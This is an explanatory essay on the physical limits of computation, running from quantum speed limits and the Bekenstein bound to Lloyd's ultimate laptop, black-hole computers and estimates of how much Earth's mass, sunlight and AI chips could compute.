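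The division does affect which programs run well. Many slow gates suit a calculation that splits into independent parts, but one in which each step depends on the one before runs faster on a few fast gates. The single gate in the first row is unrealistic because each operation would last 1.8 × 10^-51 seconds, about thirty million times shorter than the Planck time, the scale at which physicists expect current theories to fail. A kilogram computing anywhere near Lloyd's rate would therefore have to perform a huge number of operations at once.

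The theorem also assumes that the forces acting on the system follow rules that don't change with time. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (Sönnerborn, 2025), the theorem doesn't generally extend to systems whose rules do change, such as a chip driven by an outside clock signal. Bremermann's condition that the computer be self-contained avoids this problem, because the clock and power supply are then part of the kilogram.

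### Jordan's objection

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. To turn this into a limit on computing, Lloyd had to assume that every logical operation produces such a state. Brown, Roberts, Susskind and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity, action, and black holes*, called his limit on the total rate a conjecture. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed computers that exceed it.

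Stephen Jordan, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, started from a design by Richard Feynman. The design has one set of quantum bits, or qubits, for data and a row of others that acts as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit holds a 1, and its position marks how far the program has got. When the 1 moves forward one place, the machine performs the next gate, and when it moves back, the machine undoes that gate. The 1 moves along the row much like a free particle on a line, and it too can be spread out as a wave. Jordan's method runs a program of G gates as follows.

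1. Add at least G steps that do nothing to the beginning of the program, and as many to the end.
2. Start with the clock's 1 spread across the idle steps at the beginning, as a wave about G places wide. No part of the wave has reached a real gate yet.
3. Let the wave drift along the row and through the program.
4. Stop when it has reached the idle steps at the end. Every part of the wave has now passed through all G gates, so the data qubits contain the answer.

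The wave moves only about two of its own widths, so the machine passes through roughly three orthogonal states however long the program is, and a single gate barely changes the state. A wider wave also has less energy. For a program of G gates, the average energy is proportional to 1/G² and the speed in gates per second to 1/G. If the program is a thousand times longer, the machine runs a thousand times slower on a millionth of the energy, so it performs a thousand times as many gates per second for each joule. This ratio has no upper limit. The whole program takes about as long as the theorem requires for a single bit flip at that energy.

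None of this violates the theorem. The gates stay in order even though, with so little energy, the time at which each one happens is very uncertain. The uncertainties are correlated, since the 1 has to pass the clock positions in sequence. In Jordan's worked example, idle steps make the program five times longer, and the machine finishes with the right answer at least 88% of the time. He also gives a flat layout in which each interaction involves at most four nearby qubits.

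Jordan has to strengthen every interaction in the machine in proportion to G² to make its speed grow without limit at a fixed energy. He doesn't know whether a design could do this with interactions of limited strength, so capping their strength might be enough to restore a speed limit.

He considers unlimited speed unlikely in the real universe and proposes two other assumptions that would rule it out: a maximum density at which matter can hold qubits and a maximum speed for signals. If neighbouring qubits are a distance d apart and signals travel no faster than v, a gate acting on two of them takes at least about d/v. In silicon, neighbouring atoms are about 0.24 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in 8 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of silicon has 2 × 10^25 atoms. With one qubit per atom and gates acting on neighbouring pairs, it could perform roughly 10^43 operations per second.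 This estimate doesn't depend on energy and is about forty million times lower than Lloyd's figure.

Denser matter would have a higher limit. Jordan suggests that the Bekenstein bound may ultimately cap density. This bound is the most information a region of a given size and energy can contain. He warns, though, that it may no longer be clear which qubits are neighbours when gravity and quantum effects are both strong.

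### Replies to Jordan

Physicists have mostly accepted Jordan's result and argued about its scope. Deffner and Campbell repeated his conclusion in their review the same year, and Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, still cites him for the point that average energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. *Fundamental energy requirement of reversible quantum operations* (2019) also supports his result by proving that a quantum circuit can be designed so that the energy it requires doesn't depend on how many steps it takes.

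Nikolai Sinitsyn of Los Alamos National Laboratory made the most direct criticism in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017). He objected that Jordan's machines simulate circuits and "are not complete algorithms", which could make the comparison unfair. It was also unclear whether they could correct errors without using much more energy. But Sinitsyn agreed that computers can beat the limit, and he gave a simpler example. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and has to name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. An ordinary computer has to flip at least one stored bit for every 1 it reads. For each 1, Sinitsyn's machine instead rotates a single qubit by 1/n of a full flip, which takes 1/n of the time at the same energy. The intermediate states are too similar to tell apart reliably, but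 the machine never needs to read them. At the end, remainders of 0 and n correspond to opposite states, so one measurement can rule one of them out. He estimated that the trapped-ion qubits of the time could process a string of 10,000 characters with a 10% chance of error, or about 1% if the answer was decided by a vote among three qubits.

These examples don't help an ordinary digital computer. Cottrell and Montero point out in *Complexity Is Simple!* (2017) that any two different states of a classical computer are orthogonal, so each operation takes at least the Margolus–Levitin time. Lloyd's limit therefore holds for classical logic, even when many gates work in parallel. Cottrell and Montero know of no useful limit for quantum gates that change the state only slightly.

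Reaching even the classical limit may require quantum engineering. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) studied machines in which every gate produces an orthogonal state. He defined power as the machine's initial energy divided by its running time. If the system that controls the gates behaves classically, the gate rate can grow only as the square root of the power, so a hundred times the power makes the machine at most ten times faster. If the control system uses specially prepared quantum states, the rate can grow almost in proportion to power, even if the data are ordinary bits.

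Noise is the main open question. Jordan said he knew of no proof that his low-energy machines could tolerate faulty parts and outside disturbance. Meier, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Quantum Processing Unit*, analysed a different self-contained quantum computer, which times its gates with an internal clock. Its errors grow with the length of the program and shrink as the clock becomes more accurate, but more accurate clocks generally release more heat. If Jordan's machines behave similarly, long programs would need extra control energy that his calculation leaves out. For now, 5.4 × 10^50 is best understood as a limit on how many bits a kilogram can flip per second, which applies to every classical computer but not to every possible quantum one.

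### Why real computers are so much slower

Like Tegmark, Lloyd attributes the shortfall of ordinary computers to the energy locked up as mass and the huge number of particles used for each bit. The H100 chip shows how much each of these matters. Counting 256 bit operations per FLOP, it performs about 2.6 × 10^17 bit operations per second. If the chip weighs a kilogram with its board and heatsink, this speed is 33 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. At 700 watts and a little under two billion clock ticks per second, the chip uses about 4 × 10^-7 joules per tick, 23 orders of magnitude less than the energy in a kilogram of mass. With that energy, Lloyd's formula would allow 2 × 10^27 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude more than the chip achieves.

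Better engineering could close some of the smaller gap. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) attribute this gap to the millions of electrons that each gate has to move. They put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10^-16 joules, which in theory could flip a single quantum bit in less than 2 × 10^-18 seconds. Chips use so many electrons because this makes the chips reliable and easy to manufacture. Lloyd noted that small quantum computers already flipped single bits at the maximum speed for the energy used in the flip, but that energy doesn't include the energy in the atoms' mass.

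The larger gap comes from using mc² as the available energy. The theorem counts only energy above the system's lowest level, and Margolus and Levitin specify that if the lower levels are ruled out, the count starts from the lowest one allowed. A computer made of atoms has to keep its atoms, so nearly all its mass-energy lies below that starting point. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about half a billionth of its mass-energy, and splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium releases about a thousandth. Antimatter can release all of it, but making antimatter takes at least as much energy as it gives back.

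## How much information can matter hold, and what would a computer at every limit look like?

An object of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and in 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a ceiling on that amount by thinking about black holes. The Bekenstein bound is

S ≤ 2πkER/ħc,

where S is the object's entropy, E is its total energy (including the energy in its mass) and R is the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses it. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. A ball with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so if its mass is one kilogram, it can hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

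### The black-hole argument

Nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can come back out. If black holes had no entropy, throwing hot gas into one would lower the total entropy of the world. Bekenstein therefore proposed in 1972 that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, and in 1974 Stephen Hawking showed that it also has a temperature and radiates. The horizon has to grow enough to make up for any entropy that falls in. *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) describes the hardest case, which is adding entropy to a black hole while adding as little energy as possible.

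1. Take a box with radius R, energy E and entropy S, and lower it slowly towards the horizon on a string. Its weight does useful work at the other end of the string, so less energy is left to enter the black hole.
2. If the box could go all the way to the horizon before its release, no energy would be left. The black hole wouldn't grow, and the entropy S would simply disappear.
3. But the centre of the box can't come closer to the horizon than R without the bottom going in. For a black hole of mass M, the energy left at that point is E × Rc²/4GM, where G is the gravitational constant.
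4. The black hole's temperature is ħc³/8πGMk. Dividing the energy by the temperature gives the entropy that the black hole gains, which is 2πkER/ħc.
5. By the second law, this gain must be at least S.

M and G cancel, so the result depends only on the box and should hold even if there is no black hole nearby.

A related limit depends on surface area. An object can't have more entropy than a black hole that just fits inside the same sphere, because adding mass until the object collapsed into that black hole would then destroy entropy. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) credits this argument to Leonard Susskind. Bousso's *The holographic principle* gives the limit as 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre of surface. For a litre-sized ball that is about 7 × 10^67 bits, but only a black hole of about seven Earth masses would reach it. For one kilogram, the Bekenstein bound is much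 stricter.

Physicists argued about the bound for two decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that radiation near the horizon would buoy the box up, so the second law might be safe without any new limit on entropy. Bekenstein replies in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that buoyancy only makes the numerical factor somewhat larger. He also addresses supposed counterexamples, including Don Page's sphere divided by conducting partitions into n shells, where a single photon can be in any of 3n states. Adding shells increases the entropy, but the photon's energy stays about the same. Bekenstein answers that E has to include the partitions, whose charged particles have enough mass to raise the limit far above the photon's entropy.

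Bousso thinks this defence nearly made the bound trivial, because almost no complete system gets near it. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a more precise version, which compares the contents of a region with empty space. Hollands, Longo and Morsella proved a bound of the same form for waves in a simple quantum field in *Bekenstein's bound for wave packets* (2026).

In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) examined whether the bound limits every kind of information. They modelled a sender with access to all of space, signalling to an accelerating receiver with access to only part of it. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits could exceed it, but not when the sender also had limited space and energy. Zero-bits are a weaker quantum resource that lets the receiver test whether a message matches a given state. A computer writes and reads its memory inside the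 same box, so the bound should apply to it.

### Why a box of radiation holds far less

A kilogram of mass-energy could fill a box with more than 10^40 photons of the lowest energy that fits, but they could store only a few hundred bits. These photons have wavelengths about as long as the box, and the box has only a few modes, or patterns of vibration, at that wavelength. Photons in the same mode are identical, so swapping two of them doesn't produce a new state.

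Storing more information requires spreading the energy over many modes, but most of these have short wavelengths, so their photons take more energy. Thermal equilibrium is the best compromise because it has the most possible arrangements for a given energy. At equilibrium, one kilogram of energy in one litre consists of about 4 × 10^30 photons with roughly five bits each, or 2 × 10^31 bits in total. The Bekenstein bound is 75 billion times higher. The gap widens with size and energy, since the bound is proportional to ER and the entropy of radiation grows only as (ER)^(3/4).

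Atoms fall even further below the bound because most of their energy is mass, which adds to E without adding many states. Bekenstein calculated that the entropy of N identical slow-moving particles is below the bound by a factor of at least 4N^(1/3), which is nearly a billion for 10^25 particles.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" is an imagined one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs at every physical limit. The speed theorem limits it to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd calculates its memory from the greatest entropy that a kilogram of energy can have in a litre. He assumes that protons and neutrons can turn into radiation, since black holes could form and evaporate inside the machine. Counting only photons, he gets a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K and a memory of 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Other kinds of particle would add a little to the memory, but even 10,000 times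 as many kinds would raise the total only tenfold.

The working laptop would be in a controlled state, though it would look random from outside. Its memory capacity equals the entropy that the same energy would have if nobody knew its arrangement, and the computer can use that full capacity only if the arrangement is completely under control. Reilly and Lloyd express the usable memory as the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so each bit of disorder reduces it by one bit.

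It is hard to see how anyone could build such a machine. Radiation at that temperature exerts an outward pressure of about 300 trillion atmospheres. Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers* compares converting a kilogram of matter completely to energy with exploding a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. Each bit would flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second, or about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, which is too fast for any central clock.

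The laptop would also make errors and have to erase them. At 5.87 × 10^8 K, the 0.06-square-metre surface of a ten-centimetre cube radiates 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. Erasing a bit at that temperature releases at least 5.6 × 10^-15 joules, so the radiation can carry away the heat from erasing about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it can erase its errors only if it makes no more than about one in 10^10 operations. It would also have to take in usable energy as fast as it radiated heat, replacing its entire mass-energy every 0.2 nanoseconds. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the speed limit allows.

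Even this figure is too generous, because it counts one erased bit per error and leaves out the record of where the error happened. Under the formula that Reilly and Lloyd use, an error that happens once in 10^10 operations takes about 35 bits to record, so the same cooling can handle only about one error in 300 billion operations. Storing the records instead of erasing them would help only briefly, because at one error in 10^10 operations they would fill the whole memory in about 10^-11 seconds.

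Lloyd acknowledges that he is assuming such matter can be controlled. Designs for quantum computers use low energies and temperatures because control is easier there. The closest laboratory equivalent to his laptop is a collision between two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator. By his estimate, the collision performs about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits in 10^-25 seconds, but it computes only its own behaviour.

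### The black-hole computer

Compressing the laptop lets its parts communicate faster but reduces its memory. The extreme case is a black hole, which for one kilogram has a horizon radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. Its energy and maximum computing speed are unchanged. Its memory now depends on the horizon's area and is 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or nearly five petabytes, which a modest data centre can store. A black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly, but only because its radius, R, is so small.

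To compute with a black hole, a programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms it, let the black hole process the input, and read the answer from the radiation it emits as it evaporates. Lloyd estimates that the black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for some 10^32 operations. Scientific American gives a lifetime of 10^-21 seconds, and the formula in Reilly and Lloyd gives 8 × 10^-17 seconds. Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how many kinds of particle the black hole can emit, since more kinds mean faster evaporation. A typical particle would leave with roughly a million times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, and nobody knows what particles exist at such energies.

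The design also relies on several guesses about quantum gravity, which has no complete theory. Lloyd has to assume that evaporation preserves information, that the answer comes out in the radiation, and that someone can prepare the original matter so that its natural evolution performs the desired calculation. Most physicists now accept that the information gets out, but the other requirements are much more doubtful.

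In 2025 Reilly and Lloyd revisited the idea using later work on how black holes scramble information. They found that only half of a black hole's energy is available for computation, because the other half drives its random thermal radiation. The radiation is completely random for roughly the first half of the black hole's life. No one could extract results until after that, and doing so might mean measuring all the radiation emitted so far and unscrambling it. Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson have suggested that the scrambling works like encryption, which would make the answer extremely hard to decode.

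Errors are also a problem, because a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to record errors in. One that performs 10^32 operations and holds 4 × 10^16 bits can tolerate at most about one error in 10^15 operations. The allowed error rate is inversely proportional to the square of the mass, so a larger black hole would have to be even more reliable. Lloyd, who proposed the idea, and Reilly find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how to program a black hole or decode its output.

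Even the lifetime formulas could be wrong. Some physicists think that the information stored in a black hole makes it harder for the black hole to keep radiating, an effect called memory burden. In the strongest version, evaporation slows drastically by the time half the mass has gone. *The Forgetful Black Hole* (Ong, 2026) contrasts models that produce this effect with one by Tom Banks in which a black hole stores information and evaporates normally. Ong argues that storing information slows evaporation only if something writes a record, the black hole retains it, and the record affects later radiation. If each emission's contribution is tiny, random and unrelated to the others, the contributions almost cancel. By his scaling rule, their combined effect on a one-kilogram black hole would be about one part in 10^8. A strong memory burden would give the computer more time, but it would also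 delay the radiation that carries the answer.

### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also considers a kilogram that remains ordinary matter. It has about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei. He estimates that if each nucleus held one bit and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could undergo about 10^15 operations per second.

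| One-kilogram computer | Bits | Operations per second | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10^25 | 10^40 | 10^15 |
| Ultimate laptop | 2 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

This is the most useful of the three estimates for judging what rock or metal could become. It is still a loose limit rather than a tight one, a distinction Markov (2014) makes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. Markov adds that engineers' difficulties with new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet. Several known difficulties already make 10^40 look very optimistic.

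**Power and cooling.** At 10^15 operations per second, the speed theorem requires about one electronvolt per bit, or 1.6 million joules across 10^25 bits. That is more than a third of the energy in a kilogram of TNT, and the machine has to reuse almost all of it at every step. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram machine would give off 2.9 × 10^19 watts, over a million times as much power as humanity uses. A litre-sized cube at 300 K radiates only about 28 watts, enough to erase 10^22 bits per second. Pumping a litre of water through it every second might remove ten thousand times as much heat, which is still about 10^14 times too little.

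Reversible computing avoids the erasures, but its energy losses grow with speed, and this machine would run as fast as its energy allows. To stay at 300 K while cooling only by radiation, the machine could lose no more than about two parts in 10^20 of its working energy per operation, whereas the reversible superconducting design mentioned earlier loses one part in 30.

Storing one bit per atom also takes power if noise keeps flipping the bits. In *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*, Tanabe (2026) calculated how much information a memory can hold if it can't suppress the noise and must continually repair itself. If it can repair each bit at most ten times as fast as noise flips it, it can store at most 0.59 bits of reliable information per physical bit. Faster repair allows more, but the energy needed rises without limit as the memory approaches full capacity.

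If repair runs a hundred times as fast as the noise, storing half a bit per atom at 300 K takes at least 7 × 10^-21 joules per atom for each average interval between flips. If noise flips each atom once a second, a kilogram would need 70 kilowatts just to keep its data. Flips would have to be more than 40 minutes apart for 28 watts to be enough. These figures leave out the energy used by the circuits that find the errors. A memory with deep energy wells, such as engraved gold, needs very little repair, but it uses many atoms per bit.

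**Wiring and control.** Lloyd notes that getting data in and out is a problem. Reading 10^25 bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take more than 300,000 years, so the machine would need a huge number of parallel connections. A crystal whose cells communicate only with their neighbours, like the one Margolus proposed, would need fewer long wires inside, but it would still need a way to load programs and collect results.

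The parts also have to work together. In *Molecular Electronics*, Xue and Ratner explain why so many devices that worked in the laboratory never became the basis of a general-purpose computer. In a large machine, signals weaken and interfere with one another, and components vary. A useful device therefore has to restore its output to a standard strength, drive several other devices at once and remain unaffected by anything that happens downstream. By their account, only relays, vacuum tubes and transistors have met all these requirements. A single nucleus doesn't meet them without other atoms around it.

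Nobody knows how many atoms each bit would need for wiring, insulation, power and cooling. If each bit needed a thousand, a kilogram would hold 10^22 bits. That is a thousandth of Lloyd's estimate but more than ten billion times the main memory of an H100.

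## How much computation would Earth's matter and energy yield?

Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10^24 kilograms, most of it iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium. By E = mc², that mass contains 5.4 × 10^41 joules. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and Earth intercepts it over a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so about 1.7 × 10^17 watts arrive. Clouds, ice and the ground reflect roughly 30% into space. Earth absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 watts and radiates almost exactly the same amount as heat. At that rate, sunlight would take ten million times the age of the universe to deliver as much energy as the planet's mass contains.

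Estimates of how much Earth could compute start from either its mass or the available power, and the two kinds of estimate differ by nearly 40 orders of magnitude.

### Scaling up from one kilogram

Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, which gives 3 × 10^75 operations per second for Earth's mass. The figure for Earth assumes the same conditions as the ultimate laptop, so the whole planet would have to become radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, with every particle under control.

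His rate for ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, gives 6 × 10^64 operations per second for the planet, with the atoms left intact and one bit stored in each nucleus. But this figure assumes that Earth can run as 6 × 10^24 separate kilograms, each with its own power supply and cooling. The energy involved is about one electronvolt per nucleus, or about 10^31 joules for the whole planet, which absorbed sunlight would take 2.5 million years to supply.

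That is only the energy needed to start. If each operation then erased a bit at 300 K, the machine would give off 1.7 × 10^44 watts, more than 10^17 times the output of the Sun. If it ran on absorbed sunlight, it could erase at most one bit in every 10^27 operations.

### Bradbury's figure for a large planet

In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, wanted estimates that relied only on mechanisms people already understood. He cited the engineer Eric Drexler's outline of a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, and Robert Bradbury's rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet.

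Bradbury had already rejected the planet-sized computer to which people sometimes attribute the 10^42. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), he called this design, the Jupiter brain, obsolete. He argued that a computer as large as Jupiter couldn't use all the power of a star without melting and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He preferred the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer made of nested shells around a star, each powered by the waste heat of the one inside it. Bostrom's reference list includes Bradbury's unpublished manuscript on that design.

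The figure probably comes from Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes mechanical logic in which rods a few atoms wide slide back and forth. A knob on one rod can block another, much as the voltage on a transistor's gate can block a current. Bradbury wrote in a December 1999 mailing-list post that a computer of this kind would use 10^5 watts per cubic centimetre. Because the computer would be reversible, it would lose energy to friction rather than to erasing bits.

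1. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts.
2. At 10^5 watts each, that is enough to run 3.8 × 10^21 cubes.
3. At 10^21 instructions per second each, the cubes would perform about 4 × 10^42 instructions per second.

Together, the cubes would take up about as much space as the water in the Mediterranean Sea. Even if they were solid diamond, their mass would be about two millionths of Earth's. A machine like this needs a planet's worth of material mainly to collect the light and radiate the heat. In the same post, Bradbury says the matter available for radiators limits how cold the outer layers can be.

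Bostrom's wording fits this reading, because he specifies a planet's mass and not its size. But anyone who uses 10^42 for Earth in its present shape and orbit is assuming three billion times the power it absorbs. An Earth-sized ball giving off that much heat would be several times hotter than the Sun's surface.

The estimate also depends on the sugar-cube-sized computer, which nobody has built. Its stated size excludes the cooling and power supply, and Bradbury thought that circulating coolant would use some tens of per cent of its 10^5 watts. He described his paper as more a collection of notes than a formal presentation. So 10^42 is a rough estimate, even though it is far lower than Lloyd's.

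### What absorbed sunlight could run

Dividing the 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs by the Landauer limit at 300 K, 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, gives 4 × 10^37 bit erasures per second. This assumes that the machine uses every absorbed watt and erases each bit with the minimum energy. Scharf and Witkowski calculate that at most about 93% of the energy in sunlight can do useful work in surroundings at 290 K, so some of the absorbed power would be unusable. Black collectors could catch most of the light that Earth now reflects, though. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude.

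Converting erasures to FLOPs introduces more uncertainty, because the total can vary almost a hundredfold with the number format and the method of counting. At 1,000 bit erasures per 32-bit FLOP, sunlight would support 4 × 10^34 FLOPs per second. At 256 erasures per 16-bit FLOP, it would support 1.6 × 10^35. Takahashi's stricter method counts only the 16 to 64 bits that a 16-bit FLOP has to discard, which raises the total to between 7 × 10^35 and 3 × 10^36.

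A reversible machine that erased only one bit per thousand operations could do a thousand times as many operations on the same power, if it kept its other losses equally small.

Drexler's design gives a more concrete estimate. Each cube uses 10^-16 joules per instruction, so if an instruction takes about 1,000 bit operations, each operation uses around 35 times the Landauer limit. Absorbed sunlight could run 1.2 trillion cubes, which would perform about 10^33 instructions per second. Packed together, they would form a block 106 metres on each side. If the block were solid diamond, its mass would be about four million tonnes, less than a millionth of a billionth of Earth's mass.

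Turning the rest of the planet into cubes would add memory but no speed, because there would be no power to run them. Earth has room for about 10^27 cubes. Running them all would yield 10^48 instructions per second but take 10^32 watts, the output of nearly 300,000 Suns. Spreading Earth's matter over a much larger area of space as thin solar collectors could raise the total, but the result would be a computer around the Sun rather than a planet. Fuels such as uranium could also supplement sunlight until they ran out.

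### The world's AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had together sold or delivered AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The estimate used earnings reports, company disclosures and media coverage, and converted each type of chip to H100s by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, excluding the overheads of servers and data centres.

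The world's stock of AI compute is growing so fast that any figure soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025. In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million H100s. Later data suggest a higher number. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 very large sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a total of about 44 million, but this is probably too high because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

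An H100 can perform 10^15 16-bit FLOPs per second, so 20 million of them could perform 2 × 10^22 and 44 million about 4 × 10^22. These are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and the totals exclude phones, laptops and ordinary server processors. If one of Drexler's instructions is equivalent to about one FLOP, twenty of his computers, each the size of a sugar cube, would match the lower figure using two megawatts.

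### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Arithmetic | Result per second | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's ceiling | 5.4 × 10^50 × 5.97 × 10^24 kg | 3 × 10^75 operations | All mass-energy computes; no limit on power or cooling |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10^40 × 5.97 × 10^24 kg | 6 × 10^64 operations | One bit per nucleus; no limit on power or cooling |
| Bradbury's large planet | Sun's output ÷ 10^5 W × 10^21 (reconstructed) | 10^42 operations | Drexler's cubes work; a planet's mass surrounds the Sun |
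| Sunlight at the Landauer limit | 1.2 × 10^17 W ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 4 × 10^37 bit erasures | No waste at any stage; 300 K |
| The same, in 32-bit FLOPs | 4 × 10^37 ÷ 1,000 | 4 × 10^34 FLOPs | Every bit operation erases a bit |
| Sunlight and Drexler's cubes | 1.2 × 10^17 W ÷ 10^5 W × 10^21 | 10^33 instructions | The cubes work; cooling takes no extra power |
| The world's AI chips, May 2026 | 20 million × 10^15 | 2 × 10^22 FLOPs | Every chip runs at peak speed |
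| One Drexler cube | Drexler's design figure | 10^21 instructions | Power supply and cooling are outside the cube |

The results measure different things, so a thousandfold difference between two rows may mean very little. But Lloyd's ceiling is 38 orders of magnitude above the sunlight estimate, and no change of units could explain a gap that large.

About 11 of those orders of magnitude separate Lloyd's two rates. The ceiling assumes that computation uses all of the planet's mass-energy, while the ordinary-matter rate assumes that it uses about one electronvolt per nucleus. The first energy is 56 billion times the second, almost exactly the ratio between the two rates.

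The other 27 come from power and heat. Lloyd's rates assume a computer can reuse its energy forever, while the sunlight estimate assumes every operation erases a bit and so uses up some of the incoming power. Real machines fall between these extremes, but all are much closer to the second.

Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how much information processing life does. Scharf and Witkowski discuss an estimate based on the number of DNA bases in all living things, roughly 5 × 10^37. If cells transcribed all of this DNA at once, at 10 to 40 bases per second, they would perform up to about 10^39 operations per second. At around 10^-19 joules per operation, this would take 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the sunlight Earth absorbs, so cells must be transcribing only a tiny fraction of their DNA at any moment. Scharf and Witkowski also calculate a rate from the power that cells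 actually use. It is below 10^30 to 10^32 operations per second, at least ten million times lower than the estimate based on counting bases.

### What each estimate can support

Lloyd's ceiling can show that a computation is impossible. An Earth-mass computer running at that rate would need about 10^37 years to go through the 10^120 possible sequences of moves in chess, so no ordinary computer made from the planet will ever do it. The ceiling is almost no help in estimating what such a computer could do. The ordinary-matter rate gives a rough idea of how fast atoms could switch if someone solved the problems of control, power and cooling, but it isn't a forecast either.

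Bostrom needed a lower bound. His argument requires that an advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of "ancestor-simulations", each reproducing the entire mental history of humankind, so an underestimate of the available computation is harmless. He thought it hard to be confident in any upper bound, since physics has no complete theory and unknown phenomena might allow more computation, but he was much more confident about lower bounds. He therefore used Bradbury's 10^42 and put Lloyd's one-kilogram figure in a footnote.

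Bostrom concluded that this computer could run an ancestor-simulation in less than a ten-millionth of a second, but his footnote contains an arithmetic error. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, three million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and got 10^32 to 10^35 operations. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the correct product is roughly 10^34 to 10^37, and the simulation would take up to 16 millionths of a second.

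He allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude, and his conclusion would hold even if the errors were much larger. Drexler's cubes, powered only by the sunlight Earth absorbs, would run one simulation in between 13 seconds and about four hours, if an instruction counts as one of his operations. 20 million H100s would take at least 25,000 years. However, 10^42 is a lower bound only if something like Drexler's cube can work, and whether it can matters far more to his argument than whether the computer uses the power available to a planet or the full output of a star.

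The sunlight estimates are the most relevant to claims about what an AI could gain by converting Earth, because they include a power supply the planet really has. In 16-bit FLOPs, the Landauer figure is about eight trillion times the capacity of the world's AI chips in May 2026. Using all the absorbed sunlight instead of about 13 gigawatts accounts for a factor of roughly nine million, and better energy efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of nearly a million. If that capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach the Landauer figure in about 27 years, but only with both improvements. Neither improvement requires more than a tiny fraction of Earth's mass for the processors themselves.

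## Does a planet-sized computer run out of energy, matter or cooling first?

A computer turns all the power it uses into heat, apart from any energy it stores. Earth already radiates away the 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight it absorbs, so a machine powered only by that sunlight would run out of energy before it ran out of cooling. With a larger source, such as fusion, cooling becomes the limit and could remain so for millions of years. Matter runs out last, unless the machine computes reversibly and very slowly.

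### How much heat a planet can radiate

A planet has no air or water outside it to carry heat off, so it has to radiate. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a perfectly black surface radiates:

P = σAT⁴.

Here A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Doubling the temperature multiplies the power by sixteen. Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres.

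| Surface temperature | Power radiated (watts) | After subtracting absorbed sunlight (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 373 K (water boils) | 5.6 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^17 |
| 3,600 K | 4.9 × 10^21 | 4.9 × 10^21 |

The last temperature comes from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, where Anders Sandberg takes 3,600 K as the point above which molecular matter melts.

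The third column applies to a machine with its own fuel. Sunlight still warms the planet and uses up part of its cooling capacity, unless mirrors keep the light out. For a machine that runs on sunlight, this heat doesn't need to be subtracted from the cooling capacity, because the light the machine uses and the heat it gives off are the same energy.

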